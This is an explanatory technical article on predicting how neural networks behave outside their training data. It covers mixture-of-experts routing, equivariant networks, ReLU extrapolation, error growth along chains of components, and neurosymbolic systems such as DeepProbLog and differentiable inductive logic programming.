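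Increasing the size of a network improved its results on new combinations, even though a larger network has more room to memorize. Redhardt and colleagues offer an explanation. They proved that a plain network can represent all the combinations with a number of neurons proportional to the number of modules, whereas memorizing each combination takes exponentially more capacity. The general solution is therefore much simpler for large families of tasks. Earlier research suggests that training tends to favor simple solutions, though nobody has proved that it will find this one.

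The plain networks failed under the same conditions that Schug and colleagues had identified for modular ones. They could not handle a module that was missing from training, or combine groups of modules that had never occurred together. They also did noticeably worse when a few modules were rare in training, but not when a few were especially common. A developer who knew the modules behind a task could use the training data to forecast where either type of network would fail. For these tasks, knowing which modules and combinations the training data covers is more useful for forecasting than knowing whether the network is modular. Architecture still affects how much data a network needs, and Redhardt and colleagues found that transformers needed less than plain networks.

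Experiments with images also suggest that the training data's coverage matters. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), accuracy fell by 27% to 95% on unseen combinations of visual features. Training on more kinds of combination helped, but adding images of familiar combinations did not close the gap.

Coverage is harder to judge for language models. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) distinguishes two gaps that can occur even in a simple task of applying functions one after another. A function may never have come first in a training example, or two functions may never have appeared in a particular order. Checking for these gaps requires a list of the functions and access to the training data. Outsiders usually have neither for a large pretrained model, so they can't tell whether a correct answer reflects a new combination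 or a familiar one. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) gives theoretical conditions under which a language model could recover reusable skills from written reasoning, which addresses part of the problem in principle.

Some researchers doubt that good scores on new combinations demonstrate systematic generalization. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that human thought is systematic, in that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) examines a network that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had trained to learn from very small sets of examples. It reports three levels of systematic failure and concludes that the network's successes were not systematic generalization. This matters for forecasting because a systematic network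 would handle every combination of its parts, but if a network only does well on most of them, a forecaster still doesn't know which ones it will get wrong.

Measurements inside a network may help answer that. Redhardt and colleagues trained a simple decoder to read from a network's hidden layers which modules the current task involved. The more accurate the decoder was, the better the network did on new combinations. They found a weaker version of this relationship in four image generators, which they tested with prompts such as "a panda with melon as eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt". The decoder's accuracy accounted for 49% to 76% of the variation in success between types of prompt. This method doesn't require a modular architecture, but someone must name the parts in advance.

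### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

The mixture of experts is the modular design that large language models use most. It replaces the feed-forward step of a transformer layer with a router and many small feed-forward networks, the experts. A typical layer works like this:

1. The router multiplies the token's list of numbers by a table of learned weights to get one score for each expert.
2. It selects the k experts with the highest scores.
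3. It turns their scores into weights that add up to 1. The weight of expert i is e^(score of i) divided by the sum of e^(score) over the selected experts.
4. The selected experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs according to the weights. The other experts do not run.

The following example has four experts and selects two. Real experts output long lists of numbers, but here each outputs a single number. Tokens A and B are so similar that every expert gives the same output for both.

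| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 10 | 20 | −30 | 5 |
| Score for token A | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | −1.0 |
| Weight for token A | 0.73 | 0.27 | not selected | not selected |
| Score for token B | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Weight for token B | 0.73 | not selected | 0.27 | not selected |

For token A, the layer's output is 0.73 × 10 + 0.27 × 20 = 12.7.

Developers adopted this design for efficiency, not to make models more predictable. It lets a model have far more parameters than it uses for any one token. Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30.5 billion parameters but uses only 3.3 billion per token, because each of its 48 layers selects 8 of 128 experts. The savings in computation depend on scale and engineering. In *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision*, Rokah, Veress and colleagues (2026) built a small image classifier that used two of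 its eight experts for each image. It took 13.9 milliseconds to process a batch of images on a graphics processor, compared with 9.1 for a standard network of the same size, because selecting the experts took more time than skipping the others saved.

### Jumps between similar inputs

For token B, the layer's output is 0.73 × 10 + 0.27 × (−30) = −0.8. The scores of experts 2 and 3 moved by only 0.1, but the output fell from 12.7 to −0.8 because expert 3 overtook expert 2 and replaced it completely. The size of the jump is the replaced expert's weight, 0.27, multiplied by the difference between the two experts' outputs, 50.

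In a standard feed-forward step, a small enough change to the input always produces a small change in the output. In a mixture of experts, when two experts tie for the last available slot, even the slightest change to the input can decide which one runs, and the output can jump. The jump is small if the two experts produce similar outputs, such as 20 and 21. Specialization can make the experts' outputs differ more and so make the jumps larger, even though it also makes the individual experts easier to understand.

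A full model has many such switching points. Choosing different experts in one layer changes the token's representation, which can alter the choices in later layers. Choosing 8 of 128 experts allows about 1.4 trillion selections in each layer, so testers can examine only a tiny fraction of them. A test on one input is therefore weaker evidence of how the model will behave on a similar input, especially when the experts' scores are nearly tied.

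Rokah and colleagues altered trained networks' weights instead of their inputs. As the changes grew, error rose more sharply in the mixture-of-experts models than in the standard network. They attribute the sharper rise to images switching to different experts. Switching may not be the whole explanation, because one of their mixture models always blended all eight experts, so its images could not switch between them.

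### What the experts learn

Routers are prone to the collapse that Mittal and colleagues found in smaller modular networks. An expert that gets more tokens early in training improves faster, and the router may then send it even more. Developers usually add a load-balancing penalty for uneven use. With such a penalty, the experts in Rokah and colleagues' image classifiers shared the work about equally. Most specialized in one or two of the ten object types, while one or two experts contributed to many types.

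This specialization had little effect on accuracy. The three models compared had the same number of parameters and the same image-processing layers, and differed only in the final part that chose the answer.

| Final part of the network | Accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|
| Standard | 87.86% |
| Eight experts, all active | 88.24% |
| Eight experts, two active | 88.16% |

The differences are small, and all the images came from the same collection as the training data. The comparison therefore shows that using experts did no harm on familiar inputs, but it provides no evidence about unfamiliar ones.

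A model can be accurate even if its experts haven't each learned a well-defined function. If two experts have equal weights, outputs of 4 and 6 give the same average as outputs of 3 and 7, so errors in one expert can cancel errors in the other. *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) mathematically analyzes a related problem, which is how accurately a learner can recover each expert when the data really do come from a fixed number of them. Recovery becomes harder as the experts become more alike. If eight experts are all active, halving the difference between the two most similar ones can multiply the upper limit on the error by 2^14, or 16,384. If only two are active at a time, the factor is 4, and if only one is active, this penalty disappears. The real errors may be much smaller than these limits.

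Running fewer experts at once should therefore make it easier to find out what each one does. But the results for sparse routing apply to the inputs that activate an expert. If an unfamiliar input reaches an expert that never handled anything like it, the expert's behavior on its usual inputs may be a poor guide to how it handles the new one.

### Tokens that go to the wrong experts

Even well-trained experts are of little use if the router does not select them. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the router's choices in *When Are Experts Misrouted?* They had Qwen3-30B-A3B solve hard mathematics problems and kept only solutions with correct answers. For each token in a solution, they replaced the experts selected in the last layer with 32 other sets of eight in turn, each drawn at random from the router's 32 highest-scoring experts, favoring higher scores. They compared the resulting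 probabilities of the token that had actually come next.

The researchers sorted the tokens by their average probability under the alternative sets. "Confident" tokens averaged more than 90%, "ambiguous" ones between 50% and 90%, and "fragile" ones 50% or less.

| Tokens | Share of all tokens | Router's set was the best of 33 | Probability with router's set | Probability with best set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
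| Confident | 78.7% | 51.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Ambiguous | 14.3% | 1.5% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
| Fragile | 6.9% | 0.8% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

For most tokens, the choice of experts made almost no difference. Where the choice mattered, the router rarely selected the best set of experts. On fragile tokens, the best set raised the probability of the right continuation by 20.4 percentage points on average.

Part of that gap is due to hindsight, because the best of 33 sets will look good even if the sets differ only by luck. The rankings are a fairer test. On fragile tokens, the router's set was among the ten best 36.7% of the time, compared with about 30% for a set picked at random, so the router did little better than chance at choosing among its own top candidates. Three other models showed similar patterns, with gaps of 12 to 25 points on fragile tokens.

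Yoon and colleagues trace the problem to the way routers learn. In the earlier example, training on token A runs experts 1 and 2, measures the error and adjusts their scores. Expert 3 never runs, so training gives no information about whether it would have done better. Load balancing does not supply this information, because it depends on how much work each expert gets overall and not on which expert suits a particular token. The researchers retrained only the last layer's router, using comparisons between alternative sets of experts. This changed less than 0.001% of the parameters but shifted two models' success rates on competition mathematics, which suggests that some errors came from the routing and not from a lack of ability in the experts.

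These experiments used difficult problems and did not test whether the problems differed from the training data. If unfamiliar inputs contain more fragile tokens, which seems likely, the router's choices would be least reliable on the inputs that matter most for predicting OOD behavior.

### Training that takes routing into account

In a mixture of experts, safe behavior can depend on a small number of experts. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary safety training can make such a model look safer without correcting the experts responsible for unsafe answers. The router can learn to avoid those experts, or experts that already respond safely can become more dominant. When the researchers restored the original routing, the improvement collapsed.

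Their alternative switches between two stages. In one, it holds the router fixed and retrains only the experts most closely associated with unsafe answers. In the other, it holds the experts fixed and trains the router to stay close to the choices it makes when the model responds safely. In three models with up to 47 billion total parameters, this method improved safety while preserving general abilities, and the improvement persisted under the original routing. A developer who looked only at the finished models' answers could confuse the two kinds of improvement, but repeating the safety tests with the original routing would distinguish them.

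## Networks with built-in symmetry, and tracing where they will fail

Dividing a network into modules does not guarantee that training will give each module a separate job. Equivariance is a stronger kind of structure, because training can't remove it. A network f is equivariant to rotation if turning its input always turns its output by the same angle:

f(Rx) = R f(x)

Here x is the input and R is any rotation. Suppose a network predicts that a push will move a block 3 centimeters east. If someone rotates the whole scene a quarter turn counterclockwise, an equivariant network must predict that the block will move 3 centimeters north. Some outputs, such as the distance the block moves, should stay the same when the scene rotates. A network whose output stays the same, so that f(Rx) = f(x), is invariant.

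### Why the guarantee holds for any weights

Designers get this property by restricting what each layer can do. For example, a layer might receive two arrows, multiply each whole arrow by a learned weight and add the results. With weights of 3 and 0.5, the arrows (1, 0) and (0, 2) give (3, 1). A quarter turn counterclockwise changes any arrow (x, y) into (−y, x), so the inputs become (0, 1) and (−2, 0). The layer then gives (−1, 3), which is (3, 1) after the same quarter turn. Any other pair of weights would also work, because turning the arrows before scaling and adding them gives the same result as turning the sum.

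An ordinary layer can treat the two coordinates differently. If it doubles only the first, it stretches (1, 0) to (2, 0) but leaves (0, 1) unchanged, so how much it stretches an arrow depends on the arrow's direction.

The nonlinear steps need a restriction too. They can stretch or shrink an arrow by an amount that depends only on lengths and on angles between arrows, which rotation doesn't change. A chain of equivariant steps is itself equivariant, so the whole network is equivariant before, during and after training.

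If the world also behaves the same way at every orientation, the correct answer rotates with the network's prediction, and the distance between them stays the same. The network's error at one orientation is therefore its error at all of them, though that error can still be large.

### Pushing a block at unfamiliar angles

Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, tested this on PushT, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a block toward a target position and angle. Networks trained on a limited range of orientations predicted the effect of each action, and a planner used those predictions to choose actions. Wang independently trained five pairs of networks, each with one equivariant and one plain network. The average error in the block's angle was 1.0° lower on unfamiliar orientations than on familiar ones for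 the equivariant networks, and 9.6° higher for the plain ones.

In a stricter test of one pair of networks, Wang ran each of 48 tasks at a familiar orientation and again after rotating everything in it, keeping the planner's random choices the same. The equivariant network's error changed by at most 0.00005° on any task. The plain network's error rose by an average of 3.68°, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.49° to 6.02°. The equivariant network still missed the target angle by an average of 7.28°, but an operator who had measured this error at one orientation would have known it for all the others. The plain network's average error ranged from 17.9° to 30.5° depending on the orientation.

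The plain network still predicted the agent's own movement well at unfamiliar orientations, where its error stayed below 0.1 on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. Its error for the block's rotation rose from 0.77 to 2.33. A larger network would probably not have helped. *Certified World Models* (2026) compared plain networks across a 160-fold range of sizes on the same task, and none matched the equivariant network outside the training orientations.

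The guarantee depends on two conditions that a designer can state in advance. First, it applies only away from the walls of the square workspace, because near them the physics stays the same only under quarter turns. Second, the planner must treat all directions alike, as Wang's did by limiting each action to a circle. With a square limit, which looks different after most rotations, the average change in error stayed close to zero, but the error on individual tasks changed by up to 34°. The network was exactly as symmetrical as before, so the guarantee for that component did not carry over to the whole system.

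### The cost, and a substitute

Equivariance can make a network less accurate on familiar inputs. In another experiment, Wang trained networks to predict how clouds of points move in three dimensions. The table uses the same scale, where predicting no change scores 1.

| Training examples | Equivariant, every orientation | Plain, familiar orientations | Plain, unfamiliar orientations |
|---|---|---|---|
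| 16 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 2.03 |
| 128 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 1.66 |
| 512 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 3.15 |

With 512 examples, the plain network had about half the equivariant network's error on familiar orientations and seven times its error on unfamiliar ones. These networks all trained for the same number of steps. When the plain network trained for longer, its error on unfamiliar orientations fell to about 0.6 with 2,048 examples but rose again to 0.96 with 8,192.

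More varied data helped much more. In a simpler two-dimensional test, the plain network's error at unfamiliar orientations was 67 times its error at familiar ones. Adding copies of the training examples, rotated to cover every angle, reduced this ratio to 1.06. In three dimensions, the ratio fell from 951 to 1.46. Anyone who knows the symmetry well enough to build it into a network can also produce these copies, so the data can nearly replace the architecture for average accuracy. However, the copies don't provide the guarantee. When a planner used the three-dimensional networks, the ratio was 1.40 for the plain network, 1.07 for one trained on rotated copies and 1.00 for the equivariant one.

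### Why ReLU networks extrapolate in straight lines

Symmetry does not protect against other changes in the input, such as a block that is much farther away. The network's behavior then depends partly on its basic operations. One of the most common is the ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Its graph is two straight lines that meet at a bend. A network with one layer of ReLUs adds up many of these bent lines, so its output is a chain of straight pieces.

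For example, this small network matches x² exactly at 0, 1, 2 and 3:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(x − 2)

The network's bends are at 0, 1 and 2. Beyond 2, every ReLU is active, so f(x) = 5x − 6. At x = 10 the network outputs 44, while the correct value is 100. More examples between 0 and 3 could improve the position of the bends, but none would require a bend at 7. Adding layers produces more linear pieces, but the last piece in each direction still continues forever.

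Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, measured the same effect in trained networks, including some that used GELU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU and common in transformers. A GELU network trained on x² between −3 and 3 output about 1,100 at x = 200, where the correct value is 40,000.

Straight-line extrapolation is correct when the true function is also made of straight pieces and the training data cover all of its bends. For example, the function |x|, which drops the minus sign from negative numbers, equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and a ReLU network trained on both sides of zero can extend it indefinitely. But a network trained on only three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth will not reproduce the other forty-seven.

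This forecast applies to networks whose outputs have no limits and that don't rescale their internal values. Transformers do rescale their internal values, and language models output probabilities, which can't exceed 1, so we shouldn't expect a language model's answers to follow a straight line. Rocha and colleagues cite earlier experiments on eight datasets in which networks with many inputs drifted toward a constant answer as the inputs became less familiar.

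### Tracing the path to each output

Nearly every modern network contains fitted components, which are parts whose behavior is learned from data. Rocha and colleagues argue that some of a network's outputs can still be more reliable than others. Their rule is that an output inherits the limits of every fitted component on its inference path, the chain of components that computes it. Fitted components elsewhere in the network don't affect it. A developer can apply the rule by inspecting the design before training the network.

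Their test case is a function that depends only on a point's distance from the center, r, and equals 1/r². The rotation-invariant network works in two steps:

1. A fixed formula calculates r = √(x² + y²).
2. A fitted network receives r alone and estimates 1/r².

The points (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have r = 5, so the fitted part receives the same input for both and must give the same answer. Moving a point to an unseen angle leaves r unchanged, so by the rule, the network should remain accurate there. Moving it to an unseen radius gives the fitted part an unfamiliar input, and the rule gives no reason to expect accuracy in that case.

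The researchers compared an ensemble of these invariant networks with an ensemble of plain ones. The invariant ensemble's error was 0.049 on familiar points and 0.046 at unseen angles. At unseen radii it was 4.88, about twice the plain ensemble's 2.42. The rule was right that the invariant networks would be weak at unseen radii, but it gave no reason to expect them to do worse there than the plain networks. A developer who added the symmetry to make the network safer on unfamiliar inputs would have made it less accurate at unseen radii.

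Developers often train several networks and treat an input as doubtful when their answers differ, but this disagreement was not a reliable warning here. The invariant networks' disagreement was 1.85 times their error at unseen angles, similar to the ratio on familiar points, but it was no longer a dependable guide at unseen radii. The plain networks did worse at unseen radii. Their answers were wrong by 2.42 but differed by only about 0.2, or 0.09 times their error, because they had all extended a straight line in roughly the same direction.

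Rocha and colleagues use the same rule to sort neurosymbolic systems and to explain why a network with built-in energy conservation can keep the energy constant while predicting the wrong trajectory.

### How errors build up along a chain

Many systems pass one component's output to the next, or apply one component repeatedly. Rocha and colleagues derive a limit on the total error from two numbers for each stage. The first, ε, is the largest error the fitted stage adds. The second, L, is the most by which the correct version of the stage can multiply an error already in its input. If eₖ is the error after stage k, then e₀ = 0 and

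eₖ ≤ ε + L eₖ₋₁

The first stage contributes at most ε. The second multiplies that by L and adds its own ε, giving ε + Lε, and the third gives ε + Lε + L²ε. After n stages with the same ε and L, the limit is

eₙ ≤ ε (1 + L + L² + ... + Lⁿ⁻¹) = ε (Lⁿ − 1) / (L − 1)

The last form requires L to differ from 1. With ε = 0.0001, L = 1.5 and n = 20, Lⁿ is about 3,325, so the limit is 0.0001 × 3,324 / 0.5, or about 0.66. An error too small to notice in one stage could grow more than 6,000-fold. After 10 stages the limit is only 0.011, so a test on short chains could easily miss the problem. If L were 1, the errors would add up to 0.002 after 20 stages. If every stage were exact (ε = 0), the total error would be 0 for any L.

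The formula gives a worst case, and real errors may partly cancel. But a developer can't simply use the error measured in ordinary tests as ε, because the derivation requires ε to bound the error on every input a stage might receive. Errors from earlier stages can push the inputs to later stages outside the range that training covered.

In Wang's experiments, an equivariant network kept its symmetry while its predictions became less accurate. When it predicted 16 steps ahead by feeding each prediction back in, its departure from perfect symmetry stayed below 0.0000003, while a plain network's departure grew from 0.023 after one step to 0.37 after 16. The equivariant network's prediction error still grew from 0.000012 to 0.023, because it had learned the movement from data.

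### When the built-in structure does not fit

A designer can also build in a symmetry that the task doesn't have. A network that gives the same answer when an image is turned upside down can't distinguish a 6 from a 9, however it is trained. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) calls this incorrect equivariance and concludes that it always harms learning. Extrinsic equivariance is a milder mismatch, in which the transformation only produces inputs that never occur. It can sometimes help, but it can also do harm. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2023) constructs a task with four points and two possible labels. For 2 of the 16 ways to label the points, a network with such a symmetry can classify at most three correctly.

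When a built-in symmetry only partly matches the data, the damage may be limited. In tests with a reflection symmetry that held for only some of the data, *Representation Learning for Equivariant Inference with Guarantees* (2025) found that errors grew gradually with the mismatch and stayed concentrated where the symmetry failed. Wang added a force along one fixed direction, which an equivariant network can't represent. At the strongest setting, with 512 examples, the equivariant network's error across all orientations rose from 0.44 to 0.84, compared with 0.94 for the plain network, so it lost most of its advantage.

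In a related experiment, Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, found a much sharper failure. The paper studies grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. Yildirim constrained small transformers so that the vector representing each token always had length 1 and only its direction could carry information. Earlier research had found that transformers learn addition with a remainder by placing numbers around a circle, which suits this constraint, but that they use a different method to combine rearrangements of five objects. Yildirim therefore expected the constraint to speed up learning on the first task but not the second. Each result below covers ten random seeds.

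| Network | Addition: average epochs needed (standard deviation) | Rearrangements: seeds that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 54,160 (13,490) | 2 of 10 |
| Length fixed at 1 | 2,400 (353) | 10 of 10 |

On addition, the constraint made learning about 20 times faster and made it much easier to forecast when the network would learn. On rearrangements, the constrained networks learned every training example, but their accuracy on new ones stayed near chance for all 100,000 epochs (passes through the training data). They failed more consistently than the standard transformer succeeded, so a constraint that didn't match the task made the outcome more predictable but not useful.

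This experiment is only indirect evidence about symmetry and unfamiliar inputs, because fixing the length of a list is not equivariance and the test examples were drawn at random from the same set as the training examples. It does show that a structure's value on one task is a poor guide to its value on another, even when both are small algebra exercises. Yildirim's forecast also depended on knowing how trained networks solve each task, which researchers had learned by examining such networks.

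### What the rule leaves to the designer

Rocha and colleagues acknowledge that a person supplied the right structure in all their successful examples. The invariant network was accurate at new angles because someone knew that angle didn't matter, and this knowledge didn't help with the 1/r² part.

Programs can sometimes find structure themselves. In another of their experiments, a program searched formulas built from a fixed set of operations and recovered sin(x² + y²) exactly from examples. When the researchers removed sine from the set, the program returned a wrong formula, but its remaining error on the training data showed that something was missing. Wang had a program discover a model's symmetries by querying it with transformed inputs, then trained a plain network to respect them. This closed 54% of the plain network's gap on unfamiliar inputs but gave no exact guarantee.

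Reading a network's design can also suggest the wrong explanation for a failure. The Fourier neural operator, a network for solving physical equations, splits its input into waves of different frequencies and applies learned weights to the lowest ones. Xie and Luo (2026) found in *Frequency Bias and OOD Generalization in Neural Operators* that its error rose sharply when the input contained higher frequencies than those in training. Keeping 16 and then 32 frequencies instead of 8 made the error on these inputs larger and barely changed accuracy on familiar ones, so an engineer who blamed the cutoff and raised it would have made the failure worse. The inference-path rule fits this result, because the added weights were also fitted and the training data did little to determine them. It does not explain why DeepONet, a differently structured network that is also fitted throughout, lost accuracy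 more gradually.

Rocha and colleagues propose exactness as a necessary condition for generalizing outside the training data, and they state that this criterion is not a theorem. The condition isn't sufficient, because an answer can still be wrong if only part of a path is exact or if an exact component carries out the wrong rule. Whether it is necessary depends on how strictly one defines success. Every part was fitted in the transformers that handled strings ten times longer than those in training, and in the plain networks that solved new combinations of familiar modules. These results count against the criterion only if the outputs are exactly right even on the hardest test inputs anyone can choose, a standard that few practical systems need to meet.

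The rule is most informative for designs that mix fixed and fitted parts, where it separates the outputs and directions of change that have a guarantee from those that don't. In a standard transformer, every output passes through fitted layers, so the rule gives the same forecast for all of them, and we can't use it to predict which unfamiliar inputs will cause failures.

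## Neurosymbolic systems: learned perception with exact rules

Neurosymbolic systems suit tasks that divide into a part that has to be learned and a part with known rules. Nobody can write exact rules for recognizing a handwritten 7, but the rules of addition are short and always hold. A developer can train a network to read digits and use an ordinary program to add them. The program will behave as written on any input, so the developer has to forecast only the network's behavior.

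This works only if the rules run when the system produces an answer, and in some designs they don't.

### What runs when the system answers

Logic Tensor Networks use their rules to guide training. A neural network gives each basic statement, such as "there is a pedestrian", a truth value between 0 and 1. Arithmetic replaces logic, so the truth value of "A and B" can be computed by multiplying the values of A and B. *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020) describes how to build every logical operator from arithmetic, so that training can adjust the network's weights to make the rules as true as possible. Nothing enforces the rules after training. On an unfamiliar image, the network may output badly wrong truth values, and the arithmetic will combine them into a confident result. Rocha and colleagues add that intermediate values have no exact meaning. If two statements each have a truth value of 0.5,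 multiplying gives 0.25, but the probability that both are true could be anything from 0, if they exclude each other, to 0.5, if they always occur together.

Differentiable inductive logic programming uses training to find the rules. In *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, Evans and Grefenstette (2017) generated many candidate rules from a template and gave each one a weight. Training adjusted the weights so that the rules with high weights explained the examples. The researchers then kept only those rules, which form a short program that a person can read and a logic engine can run without any learned weights.

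DeepProbLog uses both a learned network and an exact solver every time it answers. In *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) use the network to turn each image into probabilities, and the solver then computes what follows from them. By the inference-path rule, the network's limits still apply to the answers.

### Adding handwritten digits

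The standard example for DeepProbLog is adding two handwritten digits. Its rule is that if the first image shows X and the second shows Y, the answer is X + Y. Suppose the network gives the first image a 90% chance of being a 3 and a 10% chance of being an 8, and the second an 80% chance of being a 5 and a 20% chance of being a 6. The solver multiplies the chances for each pair of readings, then adds the results for any pairs that have the same total. Here the sum has a 72% chance of being 8, an 18% chance of being 9, an 8% chance of being 13 and a 2% chance of being 14.

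The training data contain the sum for each pair of images but no labels for the individual digits. When the correct sum is 8, training raises the probability of readings that add up to 8. Over many pairs, the network can learn to recognize the digits. Manhaeve and colleagues point out that the system can then add multi-digit numbers without more training.

The addition is exact at any length, so a long sum is wrong only if the network misreads a digit. If errors are independent and the network reads each digit correctly with probability p, it reads all n digits correctly with probability pⁿ.

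| Digits to read | All correct, 99% per digit | All correct, 90% per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.0% | 81.0% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 34.9% |
| 40 | 66.9% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 0.003% |

Two 20-digit numbers contain 40 digits, so a network that is 99% accurate on each digit reads them all correctly about 67% of the time. The sum may be right slightly more often, because two errors can cancel. To read all 40 digits correctly 99% of the time, the network could misread only about 1 digit in 4,000.

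A developer can make this forecast by measuring accuracy on single digits, without testing any long sums. The network receives one image at a time, so the length of the sum can't affect how it reads a digit. That kind of forecast wasn't possible with the looped transformers, because the length of the whole input disrupted steps in the middle of it.

Unfamiliar handwriting can lower per-digit accuracy. If it falls from 99% to 90%, the system goes from reading most 40-digit problems correctly to reading almost none. Errors also may not be independent. Someone whose 7s look like 1s will cause the same error repeatedly, so one document may contain many errors and another none.

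Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, tested how fragile the learned part can be. They added a little random noise to images of handwritten arithmetic expressions. A system that had learned to read the symbols through a program, much as DeepProbLog does, lost 21 percentage points of accuracy even though its program hadn't changed. When a general-purpose model read the symbols instead, accuracy fell by 6 points.

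### Programs that work beyond their training data

Rules can also extend what a system learned from very few examples. Evans and Grefenstette gave their system the numbers 0 to 6, the order they come in, and labels showing which ones are divisible by 3. They called the divisible ones "Fizz" numbers, after a children's counting game. One program that the system found amounts to two rules:

1. Zero is a Fizz number.
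2. Any number that is three more than a Fizz number is also a Fizz number.

The system had to construct the relation "three more than" itself. The test covered only 7, 8 and 9, but Evans and Grefenstette state that the program works on integers of any size. They concluded this from reading the program, and they are right, because the second rule applies to 3,000 exactly as it applies to 3. By contrast, Joel Grus trained an ordinary network to play the full game on numbers from 100 to 1,024, and it failed on the numbers below 100 in every run.

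Only 10% of 200 runs with different random starting weights found a correct Fizz program. In the speech-recognition experiment, variation between runs was dangerous because accuracy on familiar recordings didn't identify the good ones. Evans and Grefenstette can pick a good run from its training error because their rules can't mention particular numbers, so a run can't fit the examples by memorizing them. If runs are independent, the chance that 100 runs all fail is about 1 in 38,000.

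This selection method assumes that no wrong general rule fits the examples equally well. The template helps by limiting the candidate rules, but a person has to write it, and Evans and Grefenstette acknowledge that it can build in knowledge of the solution. The template for Fizz specified two helper relations. *ANDRE* (2026) describes a method that learns rules without such templates.

Success rates were also hard to predict from the design. Every run succeeded on 11 of the 20 tasks. Changing the arithmetic used for "and" cut the success rate on Fizz from 10% to 1.5% in one version and to zero in another, but one of these changes raised the rate for divisibility by 5 from 14% to 35%. The method needs so much memory that its rules can relate at most two things at a time.

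In *Learning neuro-symbolic convergent term rewriting systems*, Petruzzellis, Testolin and Sperduti (2025) took the opposite approach, fixing the procedure and letting networks learn the individual rules. Given (12 + (3 − (4 + 5))), one component selects (4 + 5), another outputs 9, and a third substitutes the 9 into the expression. The cycle repeats until a single value is left. Even the arithmetic is learned, so the system contains no exact solver.

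The training problems had one to three levels of nesting. On deeper problems, the system lost much less accuracy than the Neural Data Router, a transformer designed for such tasks, and it also did better than GPT-4o. o1-preview beat it on some arithmetic and algebra problems of intermediate depth but not on the deepest. Both OpenAI models date from 2024, so the comparison gives little information about current ones. The researchers also chose their settings using problems with four to six levels, the same depths as the harder test problems in three of the four subjects. Logic, the fourth subject, is a stronger test because its problems went up to 12 levels, and accuracy stayed high.

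Two details of this system matter for forecasting. First, the component that selects an expression can attend only to nearby symbols. Versions with wider attention fitted the training problems equally well but did worse on deeper ones, so ordinary testing would have missed the difference. Second, one version stops without an answer if the selected expression doesn't occur in the formula. Most of its selection errors were of this kind, so an operator would notice them.

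### Foundation models that supply the facts

A foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, can often extract the facts a program needs with a prompt alone, so training a network through the program is no longer the only option. Stein and colleagues paired such models with programs written by people.

One test was CLUTRR, in which a paragraph describes a family and a question asks how two of its members are related. The model extracts the relations stated in the text, and the program combines them, for example by concluding that a mother's brother is an uncle. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash stayed accurate with the program as the number of reasoning steps grew, but it did worse when it reasoned in words. The program also made accuracy higher and steadier on CLEVR, a set of questions about pictures of geometric objects.

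The next table compares this approach with Scallop and ISED, two systems that train their own networks through a program. Each entry is the best result of its kind.

| Task | Network trained through a program | Foundation model with a program |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of five handwritten digits | 97.5% | 86.0% |
| Handwritten arithmetic | 96.6% | 71.0% |
| Leaf species | 82.3% | 50.9% |
| Family relations (CLUTRR) | 40.0% | 79.0% |
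| Questions about pictures (CLEVR) | 75.0% | 90.0% |

On CLUTRR, the foundation model nearly doubled the specialized system's score without training for the task. The specialized systems scored higher on the three narrow recognition tasks. The foundation models in this comparison date from 2024 and early 2025, and larger ones generally did better, so newer models may have narrowed those gaps.

Rocha and colleagues report that, on the ARC-AGI grid puzzles, systems that search for an explicit program do best when a puzzle requires combining several exact steps, while networks that produce the answer grid directly do best when it requires perceptual matching.

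### Right answers from wrong concepts

Some of the specialized systems' correct answers came from false facts. In one CLUTRR problem, Scallop's network wrongly predicted that Benjamin was Timothy's son, and the program used this to reach the right answer. Stein and colleagues examined the problems that Scallop got right and the foundation model got wrong. Scallop had the correct intermediate facts for none of these problems on CLUTRR and only 14% of them on CLEVR.

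*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) studies a common form of this problem, the reasoning shortcut. A system takes a shortcut if it fits the training data as well as possible but its concepts don't have their intended meanings. The paper's example is a car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. Since both require stopping, the network can learn to label pedestrians as red lights and still make every decision correctly. If a developer then put the same network in an ambulance and added a rule that it may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would ignore pedestrians too, because its program would apply the rule exactly to everything the network labels as a red light.

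Shortcuts arise when several sets of concepts lead to the same answer. Suppose that in the training data an image of a 3 always appears with an image of a 5, and the label is their sum, 8. Nine pairs of readings fit, from 0 and 8 to 8 and 0. If the system must also predict the product, 15, only two pairs remain: 3 and 5, or 5 and 3. The network could still read the 3 as a 5 and the 5 as a 3, in which case it would answer 10 for 3 + 3 even though its addition is exact. Adding a training example with two 3s and the label 6 rules this out, provided that the network always reads a 3 the same way.

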